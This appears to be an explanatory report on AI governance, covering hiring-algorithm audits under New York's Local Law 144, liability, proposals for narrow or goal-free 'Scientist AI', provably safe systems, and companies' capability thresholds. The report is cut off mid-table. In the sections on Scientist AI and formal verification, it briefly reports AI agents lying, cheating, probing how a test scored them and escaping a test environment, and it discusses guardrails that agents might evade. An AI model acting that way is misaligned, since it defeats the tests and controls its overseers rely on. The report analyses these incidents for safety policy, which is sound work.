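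For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs to assess. Those who worked with a better AI system assessed them less accurately than those with a worse one, apparently because they made less effort. Improving an AI system can therefore weaken the human check on its remaining mistakes.

The best counterexample comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were more likely to override the program when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault.

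These results are compatible if reviewers need information of their own. The child welfare staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. A recruiter often has only the CV that the program has already scored, and may never open the ones at the bottom of the list. Properly checking 2,000 applications at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, and the supermarket bought the program to avoid that work.

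Even a careful recruiter cannot see bias in a single case. If the program gives a woman 61 points but would have given a man with the same CV 68, the recruiter sees only the 61. Human oversight is better suited to catching obvious individual errors, such as a misread qualification, than patterns across thousands of applicants. An employer can measure how well oversight works by occasionally inserting a wrong score and counting how often reviewers notice, which would supply the kind of evidence Green wants.

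### Bias audits in New York City

Finding a pattern of bias means comparing groups, which New York City's Local Law 144 has required for automated hiring tools since July 2023. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), an employer may not use such a tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year, the results are public, and candidates or employees have received notice. The auditor must be independent, which makes this part of the law stricter than the EU's self-assessment. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly.

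The calculation itself is simple. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the supermarket, and the program selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get the impact ratio:

20 ÷ 30 = 0.67.

Under a guide in use since 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The program would have to select 240 women to reach 0.8.

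The ratio does not show whether the gap could be due to chance. If 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women had been selected, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a gap at least that large would occur about 30 percent of the time even if everyone had the same chance of selection. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it would occur less than one time in a million.

The ratio also does not account for qualifications. Part of the gap might be justified if the men had more relevant experience, and equal selection rates could conceal discrimination against the women if they were better qualified. The ratio leaves out women who never applied because the job advertisement did not reach them.

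For programs that score applicants, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but if the supermarket interviews only the top 20, it will interview no women.

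The scope of an audit can be unclear too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision, including how recruiters use the scores. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) identifies data quality and the coverage of demographic groups as further difficulties. The required audits cover race and sex but not age, so a tool that rejected everyone over 55 could pass.

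Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human decision. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters have the final say, even though the experiments suggest that recruiters often follow the program.

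*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law defined its main terms so vaguely that auditors, software companies and employers decided for themselves what it meant in practice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that job seekers cannot realistically find or use the existing notices and audits.

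Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's enforcement agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the audit suggests that the agency's earlier reviews were not robust and may have missed legal deficiencies. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

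The design has a basic flaw because the agency relied heavily on disclosures and complaints. An employer that hides its tool makes no disclosure, and applicants who do not know about the tool cannot complain. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the fines can add up, but an employer that does not expect to be caught may still find it cheaper to skip the audit.

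None of these studies measured whether the law reduced discrimination. They show that most employers published no audits, so any benefit from the published audits was probably small.

### Who compensates a rejected applicant

The EU Act does not give the rejected woman a claim for damages. She has to rely on discrimination law, which predates AI and applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

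Under European discrimination law, once a job applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But an applicant may have trouble establishing those facts, because she sees only her own rejection. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that rejected applicants have no general right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. The explanations and logs required by the AI Act could eventually provide some of this information.

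Two other European measures offer her little. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. New product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove negligence, but they apply to harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not to a missed job opportunity.

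In the first prominent US case over AI hiring tools, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of using software that automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. *Pramana* cites the case as establishing that existing discrimination law covers AI hiring tools. However, the company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting fault, so no court decided the question.

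Derek Mobley applied for over 100 jobs through the software company Workday's system without success, and is suing the company, alleging that the system discriminates by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let him sue Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers. In 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated. If software companies can be liable in this way, they will have a financial reason to find bias before their customers do.

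Liability doesn't require a regulator to approve every product in advance, but it works only after harm has occurred, and only if a victim finds out, can afford to sue and can prove the case. Federal help has also become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes rather than proof of intent. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

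### Whether the rules are worth their cost

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports the Commission's estimate that, for certain high-risk systems, compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the July amendments gave more time without fixing this.

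The cost matters most for small developers. At the upper estimate, it adds about €0.81 per applicant for a program that ranks 50,000 applicants over its lifetime, but about €81 per applicant for a specialised program that ranks only 500, which might be enough to keep the specialised program off the market. The Act partly relieves this problem by allowing smaller companies to use simpler documentation, and the July amendments extended this relief to companies with up to about 750 employees.

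For a widely used program, the cost looks low compared with the harm that a biased ranking could do to thousands of people. But this comparison assumes that the rules prevent the harm, and nobody can yet measure whether the European ones do. New York's experience suggests that under weak enforcement, conscientious employers can end up paying for audits while careless ones ignore the law and applicants gain very little. This is a good argument against unenforced rules but a weaker one against audits, which can reveal a bias that reviewers of individual applications would miss.

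Critics are more persuasive when they ask what employers would do without the software. Columbia News Service reported that New York's law was making some wary employers step back from it. If they return to reading CVs by hand, applicants may be no better off. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names.

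Rules that cover only software could push employers towards human decisions that nobody audits. The four-fifths guide avoids this problem because it applies to any selection method. A city could require large employers to publish their selection rates whether a person or a program chose the candidates. Employers would then be unable to avoid an audit by saying that a recruiter made the final decision.

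## Building narrower or less autonomous systems instead

The safeguards for hiring software work only if people can find a fault and withdraw the program. Developers can protect that ability from the start by building specialised AI, or AI that answers questions without acting on the answers. Supporters of this approach think it would still give people most of the benefits they want from advanced AI.

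### What a specialised system can achieve

A popular example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. By 2020 its predictions for many proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

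AlphaFold cannot send an email or write a computer program, and a biologist who doubts a prediction can check it with an experiment. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. Specialised systems can still be dangerous, and he would want closer scrutiny of an expert virology system even if it only answered questions.

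Specialised systems can outperform people at their own tasks, but Aguirre explains that companies stand to gain more from general-purpose AI because they can try to enter every industry at once. The same model might serve biologists, lawyers and programmers. Narrow systems may be safer, but safety alone won't persuade companies to build them if a general model does the same work for less.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

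Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He would allow systems that are high in one or two of these, with more care for those high in two.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Proposed liability |
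|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | High | Low | Low | Ordinary, very easy to qualify for |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low | Ordinary, very easy to qualify for |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High | Ordinary, very easy to qualify for |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High | Ordinary, plus existing road safety rules |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | High | High | Low | Ordinary |
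| Expert system that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Ordinary |
| AI that matches top experts at nearly everything and acts alone | High | High | High | Strict |

Making a system narrower or less autonomous leaves people a way to stay in control. A self-driving car can kill someone, but it can't write malicious software to stop engineers from switching it off. An expert system that only answers questions might be able to write that software, but a person would have to run it.

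Aguirre proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer was careful. He would also hold every company involved in the system responsible, and in some cases expose executives to criminal charges. A developer would face only ordinary liability, which depends on fault, if it showed that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. The developer would still bear the burden of proof, but choosing a safer design would make that burden much lighter. Because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, he would add licences and limits on computing power.

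The three properties are hard to separate, and Aguirre admits that pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving requires broad knowledge of the world to handle rare situations safely. When he wrote in March 2025, he could describe most general models as assistants that did not act on their own. The strongest models now work as agents on long tasks, so his plan would mean removing abilities that customers already use.

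### An AI that predicts but has no goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a capable general AI system with no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) appeal directly to the precautionary principle. They argue that most of the risk of an AI escaping human control comes from systems that combine intelligence, the ability to affect the world and the pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could affect the world only by answering questions with probabilities.

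On this view, today's models pick up unintended goals from their training. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, whose authors had goals, and then reward it for completing tasks and pleasing the people who rate its answers. Bengio suggests in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that these methods explain the misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026. His explanation fits the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how the test scored them. But that doesn't show that a different kind of training would produce an equally useful system.

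Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the latest version of the training. Suppose that hundreds of websites claim that a herbal pill cures insomnia. An ordinary language model learns to continue text of this kind, so it may repeat the claim. A Scientist AI would treat the websites as evidence to explain:

1. Software turns each page into a record of who claimed what. "The pill works" becomes "this shop claimed on 3 May that the pill works". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations go into the data as facts.
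2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the records. These must include the claim itself, so one candidate is that the pill works. Another is that the shops make money by selling it.
3. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit all the evidence. A clinical trial that found no effect would count against the pill.
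4. A user who asks whether the pill works gets the probability that it does, rather than an imitation of what people write about it.

The 2025 design also favours simple theories. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting probability, so a theory that needed ten more bits to include a hidden agenda would start out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without one. Bengio and colleagues still want more research on whether such agendas could arise.

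Under the proposal, developers must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developers rewarded the Predictor for being right, they would be training it to bring about what it predicts. The rule would let them record the failure as evidence for a later training run, but not use it to choose between versions of the current system. Companies would find this hard to follow strictly because they normally keep the versions that customers like. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, although the answer may be wrong once people do see it.

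Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a particular harm too far even with a filter on its answers. They start with randomly initialised Predictors and group them by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share, then

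probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and it would harm 100 users only if it wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

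This number is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The assumption matters a great deal, though, because a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1 percent of Predictors had that belief, *R* could be about 1 percent. Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

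The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the Predictor. As of July 2026, the software that turns sources into records had a set of requirements but no finished algorithm.

### Checking what other systems do

A Scientist AI could also check the actions of ordinary agents before they happen. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an action breaks the rule, and block the action if that probability is too high.

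Suppose a rule requires an agent to stay inside its test, and the agent proposes to log in to a server with a password it has found. There is an 80 percent chance that the server belongs to the test and a 20 percent chance that it belongs to another company. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule would stop the login, but a system that relied on the most likely interpretation would allow it.

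Small risks can still add up over many actions, as they do over many model releases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a series of individually acceptable decisions can be unacceptable as a whole, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the decisions.

The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. Developers must therefore still pay to build a very capable system. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars. By comparison, Aguirre puts investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of US dollars a year. As a stopgap, Bengio and colleagues proposed adapting existing language models as guardrails, although developers trained those models by the methods that Bengio distrusts.

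### Proving that a system stays within limits

A guardrail of this kind depends on the judgement of another AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to get a firmer guarantee. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines what counts as safe, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier might produce a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

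For example, a program might control a water tank, with the specification that the tank must never hold more than 100 litres. In the world model, water flows in at up to 5 litres a minute and the valve takes up to a minute to close. The program checks the level every minute and starts to close the valve if it finds 90 litres or more. The level was below 90 at the previous check, so it must now be below 95, and it can rise by at most 5 litres while the valve closes. This proves that the tank stays below 100 litres without testing every possible sequence of events.

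Now suppose someone installs a pump that delivers 8 litres a minute. The proof is still correct for the old world model, but the real tank can reach almost 106 litres. Accurate predictions would not guarantee safety either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, explains that errors in observation, memory or the execution of an action can also lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a stuck sensor in the tank could cause the system to make an unsafe decision.

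Writing the specification for a general system is even harder. An engineer can write "never more than 100 litres", but nobody has a similar formula for "do not harm the user". Bengio and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every possible case. A precise specification may also be the wrong one, as in Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory that follows its instruction to maximize production and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles.

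Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that it needs only enough detail for the specification and can exaggerate the dangers where people are unsure. For example, the tank's designer could assume a 10-litre pump and start closing the valve at 80 litres. Aguirre suggests proving limited properties, for instance that a person can always shut a program down. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that detect departures from the specification and keep updating a world model that people can analyse mathematically. Such agents might detect the new pump, but the proposal is a research plan, not yet a working system.

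The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools, because general frontier models had advanced so quickly. It would improve the tools instead. He has since become an adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a new focus on cybersecurity.

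Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because its specifications can be precise. For example, a specification can require that a program never read memory outside the area assigned to it. Proving this would rule out a whole class of flaws that attackers exploit. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test by combining several unknown flaws, so software with such proofs might have been harder for them to break. But the proofs would only make the software around a general AI system more secure, not guarantee what the system itself will do.

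### Whether tools would stay tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers could build AI that worked like Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete such tools. Agents don't have to wait for people to approve each suggestion, and they can learn faster by choosing what to try next.

It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent. A user can ask a system what to do next to reach a goal, have a short program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues warn that users could do this with a Scientist AI, even by accident. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Bengio's group would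 have a second Scientist AI refuse dangerous requests, with security measures and laws as further protection.

These measures can work while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the weights are public, users can remove the restrictions, so Aguirre would strictly limit which powerful models developers may publish. That limit strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that precaution concentrates power in a few companies.

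A plan can be dangerous even if the system that produced it has no goals. Suppose a government asks an AI for the plan most likely to end an epidemic within a month. The answer might be to lock millions of people in their homes without enough food, because the government asked only about ending the epidemic. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for plans can bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking AI, and they propose a guardrail that checks each plan for other harms. The guardrail would have to recognise harm in plans that people may not fully understand. Still, people can reject a bad plan before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent may already have carried out part of it.

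The commercial objection is harder to answer. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio recognises that most leading laboratories still favour agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs. If a programming job takes 500 steps and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval alone takes more than four hours, and many customers would pay extra to avoid that delay.

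Aguirre replies that strict liability would make the dangerous combination less profitable, and that tools could provide almost everything people want. He accepts that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but thinks people could build more autonomous AI later if they learned to do it safely. Bostrom would object that some people alive today would die waiting. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on limits more easily if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits.

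Both replies depend on rules that cover all the leading companies, because a company that sold only tools would probably lose customers to rivals that sold agents. Without such rules, specialised systems have the best chance in fields like protein structure prediction, where the task is well defined, data is plentiful and a laboratory can check the answers.

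## Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Since the leading companies are building general agents rather than specialised tools, they need a way to tell when a new model is too dangerous for its existing safeguards. Most of them use capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a developer must add protection or stop. Under these if-then commitments, a company names a dangerous ability in advance and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company promises to go no further until certain safeguards are in place.

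A typical threshold concerns help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without access to the model. If, say, 5 percent succeeded without the model and 30 percent with it, the developer would conclude that the model gives novices substantial help. The developer would then have to protect the model's weights from theft and make it refuse dangerous requests before releasing it.

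Thresholds appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because these people can still agree on what evidence would justify action. Thresholds also apply Alan Randall's formula for precaution, with the test supplying the evidence and the safeguards as the remedy. Anthropic published the first framework based on such thresholds in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

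### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because recursive self-improvement could bring every other dangerous ability sooner.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is that a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference. In the company's illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold advance. At double the rate, one year would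 bring two years' progress, an 81-fold advance (9 × 9).

Anthropic measures the rate with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. A threshold of 2 falls inside that range, so the measurement does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

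The people with the best access also disagreed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its August risk report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the November findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

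On 10 November Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The documentation for its newest model, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's overall rate of progress and the second concerns a single model. Relying on forecasts is sensible here, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it is over. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic withheld to avoid helping competitors.

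Anthropic commits to several projects when a model meets the threshold. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and regular risk reports with outside review. It recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including making a strong argument that no state-backed group could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

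The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for AI research if it could fully automate the work, or if it could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of a research team at a comparable cost.

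A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, met this threshold. It had only preliminary tests and expert judgements, but decided to act as if the model might be Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

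Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned such run was still on hold. The company deserves credit for acting before it had proof. But it was still defining the stricter security requirements in the weeks after the finding, and a threshold is meant to settle those requirements beforehand.

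Google DeepMind tries to gain time by setting an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company judged that the model was still below the dangerous level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

### Whether missing safeguards still stop development

In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models reached the next level of danger without adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

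Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies in the usual situation, where several companies are within months of one another and none can be sure about the others' safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to pause. In late November it postponed training its next flagship model, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

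| Company | Version of framework | If safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Must delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025; revision announced in August 2026 | Must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may relax requirements if a rival releases a comparable model |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | May put development or release on hold |

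OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the three on paper, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The company attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is similar to Anthropic's and raises a similar problem. Each company's caution depends partly on what the others do, so one reckless release could lead several companies to loosen their rules.

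### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly preferred a threshold that is easier to measure than ability, namely the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general model above 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 33 trillion tokens needs

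6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

With a threshold based on computation, regulators know early which projects to watch. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to how well the developer uses it. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

Better methods already let developers advance the frontier with less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The state still counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained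 any model above the threshold, so Anthropic would still have some duties, but a rival with equally capable models could avoid them all by staying below it.

The disclosure matters even more for treaties that would rely on inspecting large data centres. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for such plans, because smaller, unmonitored groups of computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest may still have used more computing power. A lower threshold would catch more models, but many would be harmless, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it.

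### Tests of dangerous abilities

Testing a model on dangerous tasks measures the abilities people are worried about. A small model should trigger safeguards if it can break into a power grid, while a huge model that can't do so may not need them.

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20 percent of its attempts. Over ten attempts, it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent chance of solving it at least once, so testers who allow one attempt and testers who allow ten may put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Attackers can try as often as they like. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, it found that some tests had not given the model multiple attempts and some had not let it reason step by step, but it judged the risk that it had badly underestimated a model to be low.

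Tests are also less useful once nearly every model gets full marks, because developers can no longer tell a slightly stronger model from a much stronger one. They can write harder tests, but it becomes difficult to say what a high score would mean outside the test. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that showing a model had not reached its research threshold was becoming harder, and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

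### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers set limits using a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token. Testers can then give the model text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

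loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

For example, a model that gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.83. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.83 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI published the losses of its own models. The conversion below assumes that it uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

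| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began to solve them. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. If so, AI would improve AI training methods faster than people could learn to monitor the results. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

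Perplexity is attractive as a measure because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Task tests catch only the abilities that testers thought of, whereas a falling loss is a sign that new abilities may be coming, though not which ones. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in comments collected by Mowshowitz, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the time.

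Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The unknown minimum matters because an improvement of a given size removes a larger share of the avoidable error as a model approaches it. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 48 percent of the avoidable error, and a further drop to 0.69 removes 44 percent of what remains, though the second drop is less than half as large. If the minimum is 0.30, the same drops remove only 25 percent and 15 percent. Regulators who don't know the minimum can't tell how large a step they are permitting.

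Losses are hard to compare between companies partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four bytes (the basic units of stored text) and another's average five, a loss of 0.8 per token at the first and 1.0 at the second represent the same skill, 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte instead. Microsoft also ran one of its own models on OpenAI's test text and got a loss of 0.819, or a perplexity of 2.27. That comparison works because both companies use the same tokens, but the test text is OpenAI's internal code, which OpenAI is unlikely to give every rival. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind also objected that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

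The most damaging criticism is about what happens after pretraining. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models using Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
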